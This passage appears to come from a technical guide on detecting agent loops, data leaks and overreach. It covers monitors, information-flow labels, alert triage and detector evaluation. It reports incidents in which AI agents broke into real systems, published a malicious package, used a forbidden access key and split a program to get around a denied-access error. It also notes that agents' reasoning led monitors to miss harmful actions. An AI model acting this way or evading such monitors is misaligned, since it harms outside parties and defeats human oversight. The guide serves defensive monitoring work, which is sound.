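Some loops barely increase activity. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers deliberately drew agents into a conversation with each other that lasted at least nine days. It used about 60,000 tokens, or under 7,000 a day, which would trigger few volume alarms. In another attempt, an agent started two background scripts with no stopping condition and announced that the setup was complete. The agent had stopped making tool calls, so a measure based on those calls would show the job as finished while the scripts kept running.

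### A budget the size of the job

A fixed limit on steps can't suit both a support question and a migration. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 50 steps as an example limit, which would stop version A almost immediately. A limit high enough for the migration would let version B run all night.

The operator can instead calculate the budget from the request. The migration needs one read for each of 12,400 customers, and adding 10% for retries gives 13,640. Ordinary support work on 40 customers might need three reads each, or 120. Version A stays within its budget, while versions B and C exceed theirs on the 121st read, after about 1% of the night's activity. The operator still has to find out which of the two is a loop, but much less damage has been done by then.

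The budget should not depend on the agent's own view of what the job requires. InfoQ (2026) recounts an incident from May in which an operator gave an agent full access to an Amazon cloud account and a deadline to scan DN42, a hobby network that runs mostly on small rented servers. The agent decided what the job required and ran up a large bill. Progress measures might not have revealed the problem, since an agent can do useful work on needlessly expensive machines. InfoQ also notes that cloud billing alerts lag about a day behind spending. An alert that slow would have been useless in Mandiant's case, so the operator should count calls and estimate their cost as the agent makes them.

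A budget written only into the agent's instructions may not hold either. The software company Improvado reports that its agents spent $1,768 in one night using an access key that their prompt had told them not to touch. They had found the key on the machine after hitting an obstacle, and no alert fired. This was overreach rather than a loop, and a spending cap on the key itself would have limited the cost.

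Operators can find some potential loops before deployment. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) searched agents' code for paths that could repeat forever. Unlimited retries, tool calls and conversations between agents made up 69.1% of its findings. A simple cap would contain most of these, even if the limit were poorly chosen.

### Loop and drift signals in AgentTether

*AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) combines loop detection with a check for whether the agent is drifting from its task. It defines a loop as a repeated call to the same tool with identical arguments. To detect drift, the system converts the task and each action into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measures how different they are. It flags destructive actions at a difference of 0.35, most others at 0.50 and information gathering at 0.55. A language model confirms the high-risk cases.

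The system also averages recent drift scores, giving the latest action a weight of 0.3, so that one exploratory step doesn't trigger an intervention. The averaging could hide a leak like the one in version D. If ordinary copies score 0.30 and a single outside copy scores 0.90, the average rises to 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.48, just below the usual threshold.

Zhao and colleagues tested AgentTether on 261 simulated customer-service tasks, of which the agent initially failed 123. After each failure, AgentTether diagnosed the run and gave the agent advice for up to three more attempts, intervening during those attempts if the agent went off course. It repaired 85 of the 123 failures, or 69%. Retrying without AgentTether repaired 53, or 43%.

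Advice alone repaired 74, so intervening during the run added 11. On the banking tasks, intervention rescued 13 that advice alone had not, but it failed on three that advice alone repaired. The system interrupted those three about 29 times each, compared with 11 for the ones it rescued. On the airline tasks, intervention helped two and hurt two. Zhao and colleagues note that legitimate exploration in those tasks can resemble drift.

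These results are weaker evidence for the loop and drift signals than they may appear. In the rescued banking tasks, most interventions were reminders about corrections the agent hadn't made yet. The experiment also included only runs that had already failed, so it can't show how often the signals would interrupt a successful migration.

Reminding an agent that it is repeating a call can stop simple loops. The software in *RADAgent* (2026), which automates genetic analysis, sends such reminders, and they stopped the loop in 12 of 14 cases. Blocking the call may be less effective. When Chen and colleagues blocked repeated calls and returned the earlier result, Qwen3-8B still attempted a repeated call in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without the block.

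### Where the data goes

An efficient leak passes every progress test, so the operator has to look at the data to find one. The data's destination is usually the most useful fact. In version B the data goes nowhere, and in version C it goes to an address that nobody at the company recognizes. In version A it goes to a customer system that is also new to the agent, but the ticket names that system, so the transfer is legitimate if the ticket is genuine.

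A mistake does more harm when the data is sensitive. An agent can send a price list that is already on the company's website almost anywhere, but not customers' addresses. The operator should also ask whether the task requires the data to leave the company. A migration has to copy customer records into the new system, but it doesn't require a copy outside the company.

Recording where an agent sends data is harder than it seems, because fetching a web page also sends information. An agent can put a customer's name into the address it requests, and whoever runs the website can store it. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) mentions OpenAI agents that wrote to a public wiki although they had permission only to read the web. Anyone who logs web requests as harmless reads would miss data sent this way.

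In a Google example described by Pogorelec, a user asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time, and the agent keeps calling its listing tool from a new starting point until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. The agent produces no errors and breaks no explicit policy, but the pattern is unusual. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, Google's detector looks for loops and excessive use of resources. A long run of calls to one tool could suggest either.

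Suppose the catalogue has 5,000 items, and the agent makes 50 calls that each return 100 new items, then stops. That rules out a loop, but the cause could still be a stocktake, a misunderstanding or a competitor copying the catalogue.

The operator should next check the user's request. "Show me 100 at a time" might mean that the user wants every page, or only that the screen should show 100 items before the user asks for more. If the user asked for each page, the agent did as it was told, and the operator should check whether this user is allowed to have the full list. The operator should then find out what the catalogue contains and where the pages went. If the pages hold public prices and went to the user's screen, there is little to investigate. If they include confidential supplier costs and the agent saved them to an outside file-sharing site, the operator probably has a leak, even though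 the calls to the inventory tool are the same in both cases.

### Labels that follow the data

Checking destinations by hand becomes impractical when an agent combines files, renames them and passes them between tools. Information-flow control automates the work by attaching labels to data and carrying them along as software uses it. A confidentiality label can list who may read the data. Anything made from several sources gets only the readers they have in common:

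readers(result) = readers(source 1) ∩ readers(source 2) ∩ …

If only the support team and the new customer system may read customer records, and anyone may read the price list, then only that team and that system may read a file that combines the records with the price list. Another label shows whether the data is trusted, and one untrusted source makes the whole result untrusted.

FLOWSH, developed mainly at Microsoft, applies this to an agent's shell, the program that runs its typed commands. It works in three steps:

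1. It runs each command in an isolated environment and records every file the command opens. The command takes on the labels of those files, as well as those of the agent's earlier reading and any website it contacts.
2. All network traffic passes through a checkpoint, which compares the command's labels with each destination and holds back any request that breaks the policy. The agent can then ask the user to approve it.
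3. Files that the command writes inherit its labels, so the restrictions still apply if another command sends the data a week later.

The labels don't depend on recognizing the data, so they would still apply if the agent compressed or encoded the records. The checkpoint would also catch a loading tool that secretly sent copies to an analytics company, as long as the tool ran on the agent's machine. If the copying happened on the tool maker's server, the checkpoint would miss it, because only the permitted request would pass through.

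Whether FLOWSH would stop the leak in version D depends on the policy. One policy that Kim and colleagues describe allows a transfer if the recipient is a permitted reader or if everything that influenced the command is trusted. This policy would block a transfer caused by an instruction planted in a customer's comment if the operator had labeled customer records as untrusted. But if the operator had labeled the whole internal database as trusted, and the agent decided on its own to make an off-site backup, the policy would allow the transfer. To stop overreach as well as prompt injection, the policy has to require a permitted reader for every transfer.

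Kim and colleagues compared FLOWSH with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee safety. On 17 office tasks, FLOWSH needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, FLOWSH needed 22.5 times fewer approvals, and its completion rate was 9.7 points lower. None of the attacks in the 19 prompt-injection cases succeeded, even when the researchers let the attacker control everything the model wrote after the injection. This is a strong result for the enforcement, but it depends on correct labels, and a company with years of unlabeled files would have a lot of labeling to do first.

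Labels also tend to spread too far. FLOWSH gives each file one label and counts a file as read even if the command only opens it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the extreme case label explosion, in which every piece of data carries every label, making the labels useless. Someone then has to approve exceptions, such as releasing a monthly total calculated from confidential records.

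A transfer can also have more than one recipient. *Agent libOS* (2026) requires an operation to declare all of them, so that an agent can't get approval for an email to a colleague and add an outside address as a blind copy. By default, it treats unknown destinations as untrusted and blocks anything above normal sensitivity from being sent to them.

Labels that list who may read the data can stop a theft even when a false ticket makes every copy match the request. If the owner of the customer data controls that list, the ticket can't add the thief's address to it, and the transfer fails.

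### Following the 300 records

Version D passes every test based on volume or progress. If the migration takes one read and one write per customer, version A has made 24,000 calls and version D has made 24,300, or 1.25% more. The agent could even send all 300 stolen records in one upload, which would add a single call. At 2 kilobytes each, the records total 600 kilobytes, less than many photographs. Version D's novelty ratio is 1, it has 400 customers left, and it is within its budget.

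The operator therefore has to list every place each record went. In this case, 11,700 records went only to the new customer system, and the other 300 were also copied outside. A label on the exported file could block the outside copy or raise an alarm, but it wouldn't show which customers the leak affected if all the records were in the same file. To identify them, the operator needs a log of the customer numbers in each transfer.

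The table assumes that the ticket is genuine and that the agent in version C reads each record once. The signal that decides each version is in bold. Version A has two bold signals because falling distance rules out a loop but not a leak.

| Signal | A: migration | B: loop | C: theft | D: migration with a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | 12,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Novelty ratio | 1 | **0.003** | 1 | 1 |
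| Distance to the stated end | **Falls to 400 customers** | Stops falling | No stated end | Falls to 400 customers |
| Read budget for the task | 13,640 | 120 | 120 | 13,640 |
| Sensitivity of the data | High | High | High | High |
| Main destination | New customer system | None | **Unknown outside address** | New customer system |
| Is that destination new to the agent? | Yes | No destination | Yes | Yes |
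| Records sent to someone who may not read them | **0** | 0 | 12,000 | **300** |

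## Deciding what to do with an alert

When the support agent's 12,000 reads trigger an alert, someone has to decide whether to leave the agent alone, slow it down or stop it. Most such alerts come from legitimate work, and few teams have time to investigate every one thoroughly. It helps to start with the quickest checks and to decide in advance how much evidence each response requires.

### The order of inquiry

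1. Find the task. The reviewer looks up the session's ticket in the ticket system, using the number that the system attached to the agent's calls.
2. Look for a planned change, such as a new model, a tool update or a bulk job that somebody scheduled for that night.
3. Check the scope, by comparing the agent's actions and targets with what the ticket permits.
4. Check progress and destination. The reviewer counts the different records the agent has read and lists every place it has sent data.
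5. Ask the person responsible for the work, through a channel that neither the agent nor a thief is likely to control.

Version A, the migration, passes the first four checks within minutes. Version C fails immediately because it has no ticket, and version B fails when the reviewer sees that the agent keeps rereading 40 records. Version D fails only when somebody lists the destinations.

Asking a person comes last because it interrupts someone and the answer may take hours. The one exception is when records are going to an unknown address right now. The operator should then block that address before looking for the ticket.

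A hijacked agent may be able to write a reassuring comment on its own ticket, and a thief who has taken over the requester's account can confirm the request by chat. Calling the requester at the number in the staff directory avoids both problems. If the requester might be the thief, the reviewer should call the owner of the customer data instead. The question also needs to be specific. In version D, the requester would truthfully answer yes to "Did you authorize this job?" but no to "Did you ask for 300 records to go to this address?"

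### Why the agent's own account is weak evidence

The agent is usually the easiest to ask, since it answers at once and can see the whole session. But its answer can be badly wrong, as Anthropic found when investigating incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) reports that the prompts had wrongly told the models they had no internet access. In their written reasoning, the models mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the test).

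Anthropic revised this explanation on September 9, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It still gave the misconfigured test environment as the immediate cause, but also blamed the models for recklessness and biased reasoning about whether the systems were real. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

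The strongest evidence came from a session in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and fifteen outside machines installed it. Anthropic showed each tool result from that session separately to other copies of the model, which judged that 79% of them came from real systems. During the session itself, the model clearly recognized evidence that the systems were real at only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic found no sign that the model knew its reasoning was misleading, so an agent can give a false account without lying.

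The model's answers also depended on how the researchers asked. When they described a question as a private note that the operators would not read, the share of answers admitting possible real harm rose from 13% to 27%.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company and attacked anyway. When the researchers replayed the session and asked the model whether it had authorization, it said yes 75% of the time and was unsure the rest of the time. When they asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live systems, the model conceded every time that the authorization did not cover them. Asking for a specific grant is better than asking a yes-or-no question. But Anthropic doesn't report asking the same questions of an agent that did have permission, so part of the reversal may come from a tendency to back down under pressure.

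An agent's reasoning can also mislead a model that reviews its work. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, which reads sessions after they end, on the recorded incidents. The monitor flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when the agent's reasoning was left out, but about 1% when it was included, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as a simulation.

Removing the reasoning doesn't always help. In another incident, the monitor probably caught an internal research model's break-in only because the model noticed and described the harm it was causing. An operator could run the monitor with and without the reasoning and review any session that either run flags, though this would produce more false alarms.

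An explanation is still useful as a lead. If the agent in version D claims that the migration guide requires an outside backup, the reviewer can open the guide and may clear the alert if it does require one, but can't clear it on the agent's claim alone.

### Giving an AI investigator local knowledge

A language model can do much of this inquiry, but it needs information about what is normal at the company. In *Know the Normal, Track the Attack*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) examined reports from an earlier system that lacked this information. The system had treated vmstat and lsof, ordinary tools for checking a computer's memory and open files, as an attacker's reconnaissance.

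ANCHOR investigates suspicious activity in computers' audit logs. It first learns from a period of normal operation which programs usually start which others, which ones contact outside addresses and how common each program or file is. A language model then compares each piece of evidence with the relevant parts of this baseline and with a list of high-risk behaviors, and labels it likely benign, suspicious or highly suspicious.

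If the label is "suspicious", ANCHOR looks up the normal record of every program, file and address involved, and the model judges again. This second check cleared vmstat. ANCHOR adds only highly suspicious findings to the case notes that the model reads when it examines later evidence, so that a weak early guess is less likely to influence the rest of the investigation.

On one of the six test datasets, the model found 7 of 16 known traces of the attack when it had only the selected evidence, and 14 when it also had the descriptions of normal activity and the case notes. Most of the improvement came from the descriptions. Investigating a full day of logs cost $0.67 on that dataset and $1.31 on another. The model did much worse on Android devices, finding 3 of 14 traces in one dataset and 7 of 18 in the other.

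Zheng and colleagues tested ANCHOR on attacks that human experts simulated on ordinary computers and phones, so the results may not carry over to AI agents. One of its rules would also be a problem for new work, because it raises the label to "highly suspicious" without further review whenever suspicious evidence involves anything with no record of normal activity. The new customer system in version A has no such record, so an operator who adapted ANCHOR for agents would have to accept a genuine ticket as evidence that a new destination is legitimate.

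Analysts can also add false alarms to ANCHOR's description of normal activity, which should prevent repeats. But if an analyst mistakes a real leak for a false alarm and adds it, similar leaks will look normal.

### What two more checks do to the odds

In the invented example of 100,000 sessions, a volume alarm raised 2,005 alerts, of which 5 were misbehavior. Suppose that comparing each alert with a baseline for its task clears 95% of the legitimate jobs and leaves 4 of the 5 bad ones flagged. Checking the remaining alerts against the request then clears 90% of the remaining legitimate jobs and leaves 83% of the remaining bad ones flagged.

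| Evidence so far | Legitimate jobs left | Bad jobs left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 2,000 | 5 | 0.25% |
| Volume and task context | 100 | 4 | 3.8% |
| Volume, task context and intent | 10 | 3.3 | 25% |

Bayes' rule gives the same result. The context check keeps 80% of bad jobs and 5% of legitimate ones, so it multiplies the odds of misbehavior by 16. The intent check multiplies them by 8.3. Together they raise the odds from 1 to 400 to about 1 to 3, so a reviewer needs to open about four alerts for each real case instead of about 400.

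These rates are invented, although 83% matches the share of real overreach that Anthropic's classifier caught in March. The calculation assumes that the intent check works as well on the 100 leftover jobs as on any others. It may not, because those jobs are likely to be strange, with vague tickets or unfamiliar tools. If the intent check cleared only half of them, precision would be about 6% instead of 25%.

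The checks can also miss the same misbehavior. If both rely on the ticket, a forged ticket can get a theft past both. Even without forgery, the two checks in the example wrongly clear an average of 1.7 of the 5 bad jobs.

### When intervening is worth the cost

At a precision of 3.8%, 96% of the alerts are still false. Whether that is too low to act on depends on how much harm would come from acting on a false alert and how much from ignoring a true one.

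Let p be the probability that an alert is misbehavior, C the cost of stopping honest work and L the loss that stopping misbehavior would prevent. Intervening saves L with probability p and wastes C with probability 1 − p, so it is worthwhile when

pL > (1 − p)C

Moving the terms with p to one side gives p(C + L) > C, and therefore

p > C / (C + L)

Suppose that pausing an honest job costs $500 in delay and staff time, and that pausing a theft prevents a loss of $50,000. A pause is then justified if the probability of theft is above 500/50,500, or about 1%. The probability is only 0.25% based on volume alone, but 3.8% based on volume and context together, which is high enough to justify a pause.

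Pausing all 2,005 jobs would cost $1,000,000 in interrupted honest work and prevent $250,000 in losses. Pausing only the 104 that remain after the context check would cost $50,000 and prevent $200,000 in losses, a net gain of $150,000.

If the operator waited for the intent check before pausing any jobs, it would miss more thefts but interrupt only 10 honest jobs, and the net gain would rise slightly to about $161,000. This assumes that the check is instant. If about 7% of the loss occurred during the wait, pausing straight after the context check would have been better. It therefore makes sense to pause first and run slow checks during the pause.

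Slowing the agent is cheaper. If it costs a legitimate job only $50, the threshold is 50/50,050, or about 0.1%, and a volume alarm is enough to justify it. But that assumes slowing prevents the whole loss. At odds of 1 to 400, a response that costs $50 has to prevent at least $20,000 in losses to be worthwhile. Slowing the agent might do that if a reviewer looks at the session within a few minutes, but probably not if nobody looks until morning.

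L includes only harm that the operator can still prevent. Once the agent in version C has sent 11,900 of its 12,000 records, a pause will prevent very little harm, which is a strong argument for small, early interventions. The downside of pausing, C, also varies. Pausing a migration with a whole weekend to spare does almost no harm, while stopping a payroll run halfway could leave some employees unpaid.

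The threshold is only as accurate as these estimates. If the preventable loss is $5,000, the threshold for a $500 pause rises to 9%, and the context check no longer provides enough evidence to justify one. Operators should agree on the figures for each kind of job beforehand, preferably with the people who own the data, because a tired reviewer at night will be tempted to choose whichever figures let them finish quickly.

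### A ladder of responses

The same rule gives a threshold for stronger responses. The table keeps the preventable loss at $50,000 and adds two more invented costs.

| Response | Cost to an honest job | Threshold | Evidence that would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the agent and record more detail | $50 | 0.1% | Volume (0.25%) |
| Pause the agent and call the person responsible | $500 | 1% | Volume and context (3.8%) |
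| End the job and revoke its credentials | $5,000 | 9% | Volume, context and intent (25%) |
| Shut down every copy of the agent | $50,000 | 50% | A confirmed leak |

When the probability passes the threshold for a response, that response is better than doing nothing, but a milder one may be better still. If slowing the agent prevents half the loss, it is a better choice than pausing while the probability is below about 1.8%. Revoking credentials makes sense only if it prevents something that a pause would not, such as another session using the same stolen key.

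Some responses stop only the doubtful part of the work. In version D, the operator can block the outside address while the migration continues, with almost no disruption to the honest work. Anthropic describes a similar case of its own, in which Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. The classifier blocked that step and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

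Warning the agent takes little effort but is unreliable. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 session with a reminder to stay within the task's scope, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the latest message, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since. In a limited set of replays with Claude Code's classifier, Mythos 5 often tried to get around a block with a similar action, which the classifier also blocked. An operator who blocks one action should therefore watch what the agent tries next.

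A pause is less disruptive if the agent can resume afterwards. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for a model that works alone for long periods. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less often.

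Stops are harder to reverse in the monitoring that OpenAI provides to outside developers. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, developers generally can't resume a conversation that the system has stopped. If losing the session raised the cost of a false alarm from $500 to $2,500, the threshold would rise to 4.8%, and the 3.8% from volume and context would fall below it.

OpenAI treats a flag as a reason to review the agent's actions, not as proof that the agent disobeyed. It tells developers to stop sending actions, avoid automatic retries and keep the records. The person responsible should then compare what the agent did with the intended work.

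Because this monitor runs alongside the agent, a harmful action may be complete before the alert arrives, and stopping the conversation doesn't undo it. An alert marked as paused means only that OpenAI registered the block, so the developer still has to check the tool records to see whether the work stopped.

Anthropic uses a stricter response in its test environments. If a classifier detects an escape attempt or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. That seems right for a test, because little is lost by abandoning a run, while an escape could harm outsiders. The same policy would be disruptive if it stopped a customer's migration halfway.

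### Staged review in practice

Companies that monitor agents at scale usually begin with a filter that needs little compute, then run more intensive analysis on what remains. In Google Cloud's Agent Anomaly Detection, lightweight statistical models first flag unusual sessions. A slower analysis then produces an assessment of these sessions with an explanation, and a third layer checks individual tool calls and their arguments. All of this runs on logs and traces, so it doesn't delay the agent, but it can't block an action before it happens.

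The order of the layers could be a problem for version D. The leak shows up only in individual calls, and the layer that examines calls will never receive the session if the first layer classifies it as similar to an ordinary migration.

OpenAI uses a powerful model from the start. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed the company's internal coding sessions within 30 minutes after they ended. The model could see the agents' reasoning and actions, and it sent suspicious cases to people. In five months it reviewed tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts. No real session reached the highest severity level.

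That works out at about seven moderate alerts a day, few enough for people to read each one carefully. But many came from tests that OpenAI's own staff had planted, so the total doesn't show how often agents misbehaved. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, which is reassuring, but employees report only what they notice. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet measure the monitor's miss rate on real work with confidence.

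One alert led OpenAI to rewrite its own instructions, a repair that isn't on the ladder. An agent had received an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it, including splitting a suspicious program into harmless-looking pieces, before switching to a permitted method. OpenAI found that its instructions had encouraged the workarounds. According to Tarre, similar incidents became less frequent after the rewrite but did not stop.

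The largest published review is probably Anthropic's search for more break-ins like the ones it reported in July. Its original search of about 141,000 test runs had missed a group of runs with internet access. Staff came across those transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident in them. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, to Claude for review. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

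At this scale, the alerts from even a very good second stage need further sorting. If Claude had wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of those 9.2 million transcripts, people would have had about 9,200 false alarms to check.

The first stage discarded transcripts with no trace of internet access. This should have lost few real cases, because a model can't break into an outside company's systems without a connection to them. Selecting every session that sent data to an unapproved destination, however little, would be a better first filter than volume for finding leaks by the support agent.

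### What human approval adds

A person often makes the final decision, but this may add little protection. In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task with Claude Code. They knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

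The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), and Claude Code's classifier blocked 937 (89.0%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so they were a very weak backup. Requiring approval from both would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The study has several limits. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than a company's engineers. The commands were clearly dangerous, but the hard cases for an operator look like legitimate work. The published comparison also doesn't report how many harmless commands each side blocked.

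Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and those who approve actions manually may be doing riskier work.

The testers were approving requests in the middle of other work, and their performance fell as the requests piled up. None of this shows how well a reviewer would do with a single alert, the ticket, the list of destinations and time to think. An operator who filters alerts first can ask people for fewer decisions and give them better evidence for each one.

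Reviewers can still dismiss a correct alert. When Anthropic used automated monitors to find flawed training environments, some human reviewers wrongly rejected the flags as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in use longer. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. The support agent's operator could require whoever closes an alert to name the line of the ticket that permits each destination. The reviewer in version D would find no such line for the 300 copies.

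## Testing whether a detector separates new work from misbehavior

A detector can do well on a test without recognizing misbehavior. Suppose an operator tests one on 100 thefts like version C and 100 ordinary support sessions. Every theft involves thousands of reads and an address the agent has never used, and the ordinary sessions have neither. A volume alarm and a rule that flags any new destination would both get perfect scores. Both would also flag the migration in version A, but the test won't show this because it contains no migrations.

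### One trace, two tickets

A better test uses pairs of cases with the same volume, tools and novelty, in which only the authorization differs. The easiest way to make a pair is to keep the trace and change the ticket. For example, suppose an agent copies 12,000 records to a system it has never used. In version A, the ticket names that system, and in version B, it names a different one. A detector that doesn't use the ticket has to classify both cases the same way.

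A detector could still cheat by reading only the ticket, if the tickets in the bad cases happen to share some odd wording. Using two tickets and two traces in every combination prevents this:

| | The agent copies the records to system X | The agent copies the records to system Y |
|---|---|---|
| **The ticket names X** | Authorized | Unauthorized |
| **The ticket names Y** | Unauthorized | Authorized |

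Each ticket and each trace now appears in one authorized case and one unauthorized case, so the detector has to compare each ticket with its trace. X and Y should be equally new to the agent and have equally ordinary names. Unlike in version C, the unauthorized cases have genuine tickets, so a detector can't pass by checking only whether a ticket exists.

The operator can keep version D's trace and add a line to the ticket asking for 300 of the records to be sent to the outside address, perhaps for an auditor. The detector should flag the copies under the original ticket and allow them under the new one.

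Version B needs a different kind of partner because the agent has permission for every read in the loop. A ticket could ask the agent to check 40 accounts for changes every two minutes for ten hours, which also comes to 300 reads of each account. The novelty ratio is 0.003 in both cases, and only the ticket shows that the rereading has a purpose.

To score the test, let n be the number of pairs, b the number in which the detector flags only the bad case, and c the number in which it flags only the good one. Then

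detection rate − false positive rate = (b − c) / n

If the detector flags only the bad case in 45 of 100 pairs, only the good case in 5, both in 30 and neither in 20, its detection rate is 75%, its false positive rate is 35%, and the difference is 40 percentage points. For a volume alarm, the difference is 0 because it always flags both cases in a pair or neither.

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, used a similar design to study errors rather than authorization. Each agent did the same task twice with simulated tools. In one run, software replaced one argument of the first tool call with a wrong but valid value, such as another patient's identifier. Over 1,085 pairs of runs, the share of wrong answers was 52.4% without the replacement and 74.5% with it. Gurram also tested a monitor that reacts to repeated tool errors. It did not detect the replacement,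 because looking up the wrong patient produces no error message. It fired on 3.2% of 374 runs with the replacement and on 3.5% of the same tasks without it.

The test also needs legitimate tasks that the detector has never seen, because matched pairs don't show how it handles unfamiliar work. The operator should hold back whole kinds of work, along with the tools and destinations they use, because holding back random sessions leaves other sessions of the same task in the training data. For example, a detector trained on refunds and support questions might be tested on a migration and a bulk deletion. Some of the new tasks should be unauthorized, since otherwise a detector that accepts everything new would pass.

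### What to report

An evaluation needs a separate false positive rate for legitimate new tasks. Suppose a test has 1,000 legitimate sessions, of which 20 are new kinds of work, and the detector flags 12 of those 20 and 8 of the other 980. Its overall false positive rate is 2%, but its rate on new work is 60%.

Miss rates have the same problem, so the operator should report one for each cause: loops, honest mistakes, overreach, prompt injection and false tickets. A detector that misses 2 of 90 prompt injections and 6 of 10 cases of overreach has an overall miss rate of 8%, which would mislead a company worried about overreach because the miss rate for overreach is 60%.

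Precision on a matched-pair test is a poor guide to precision in deployment, because half the test cases are bad. The operator has to recalculate it for the real base rate with Bayes' rule, as for the volume alarm. With a miss rate of 17% and a false positive rate of 2%, precision is 98% on a balanced test but 0.2% if 5 sessions in 100,000 are bad. The false positive rate has to come from the company's normal mix of sessions, because the matched pairs are harder than most daily work and would give too high a rate.

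An evaluation should report precision together with the number of alerts per reviewer per day. Suppose the 100,000 sessions in the invented example take place over 20 working days and the company has two reviewers. The volume alarm's 2,005 alerts come to about 50 per reviewer per day, which would take more than 12 hours at 15 minutes each, so the reviewers would start to skim. The 104 alerts left after the context check come to fewer than three per reviewer per day.

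The last measure is the time from the first bad action to its detection. Averaging only the cases that the detector caught makes the detector look faster than it is. If it catches six planted leaks within five minutes and never finds the other four, the report should give both facts, because the average leaves out the four it missed.

### What small samples permit

Anthropic's permission classifier for Claude Code let through 17% of 52 overreaching actions in March, or about 9. The true rate could be quite different. A common way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

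[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Nine misses in 52 cases give a range from about 9% to 30%. A company that can accept one miss in ten but not three in ten can't tell from this sample whether the detector is good enough. Ten times as many cases with the same miss rate would narrow the range to 14–21%.

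The interval is just as wide for an agent's behavior. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with an interval from 11% to 35%). These labels are suitable for testing whether a detector separates new work from misbehavior, because a run counted only if the model went beyond the intended scope of the test. Going online was not in itself a violation, since the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

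A detector that makes no errors in n test cases could still have a true error rate as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Uber's detector flagged none of the 260 harmless tasks on its benchmark, so its false positive rate could be up to 1.2%. At 10,000 sessions a day, a 1.2% rate would produce more than 100 false alarms daily.

Small error rates also add up within a session. If Anthropic's classifier checked every call in a harmless 200-call session and its errors were independent, its 0.4% false positive rate would give a 55% chance of at least one false block. Errors in real sessions probably cluster, so the operator should also count how many harmless sessions contain a false block.

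To keep that share at 5% with 200 independent calls, the classifier could wrongly block only about one call in 3,900. Showing that the rate is this low would take nearly 12,000 harmless calls with no false blocks.

### Flagging at random

Any detector that flags enough sessions will catch some misbehavior, so the operator should compare it with random flagging at the same alert rate. Gurram's study shows how much this comparison can matter. Its monitor withholds the agent's answer if the run contains two tool errors or the answer contains a number that no tool returned. On 600 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, it withheld 33.5% of the answers. The share of tasks with a wrong answer fell 23 points, from 55.8% to 32.8%.

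But withholding a third of the answers at random would also remove about a third of the wrong ones:

55.8% × (1 − 0.335) = 37.1%

That accounts for nearly 19 of the 23 points. Only about 4 came from the monitor's ability to pick out wrong answers, and all of those came from the rule about tool errors. On tasks where that rule withheld an answer, the agent without the monitor was wrong 85% of the time. On tasks where the rule about numbers withheld an answer, it was wrong 24% of the time, well below the 56% for all tasks, partly because the rule flagged list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported numbers.

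Even the 4 points may be an overestimate. The original scoring counted an answer as correct if it shared words with a reference text, but those texts described the task without giving the answer. Gurram recalculated the correct answers from the simulated tools for 475 of the tasks. The monitor had withheld answers on 186 of these, and the unmonitored agent had been wrong on 100 of those 186. Withholding the same number at random would have caught about 130 wrong answers. Some of the shortfall may be chance, since two identical runs of this model disagreed on about 15% of labels, but the result is no evidence that the monitor could pick out wrong answers.

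Gurram measured wrong answers rather than unauthorized actions, but the comparison works for alerts too. An operator who flags 2% of sessions at random will catch about 2% of the misbehavior. The volume alarm did much better, catching all five bad sessions by flagging 2% of the invented 100,000. Random flagging among sessions of the same size is harder to beat. Choosing 104 of the 2,005 bulk sessions at random would catch about 0.26 bad sessions on average, while the invented context check caught four.

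### What TrajBench labels as an anomaly

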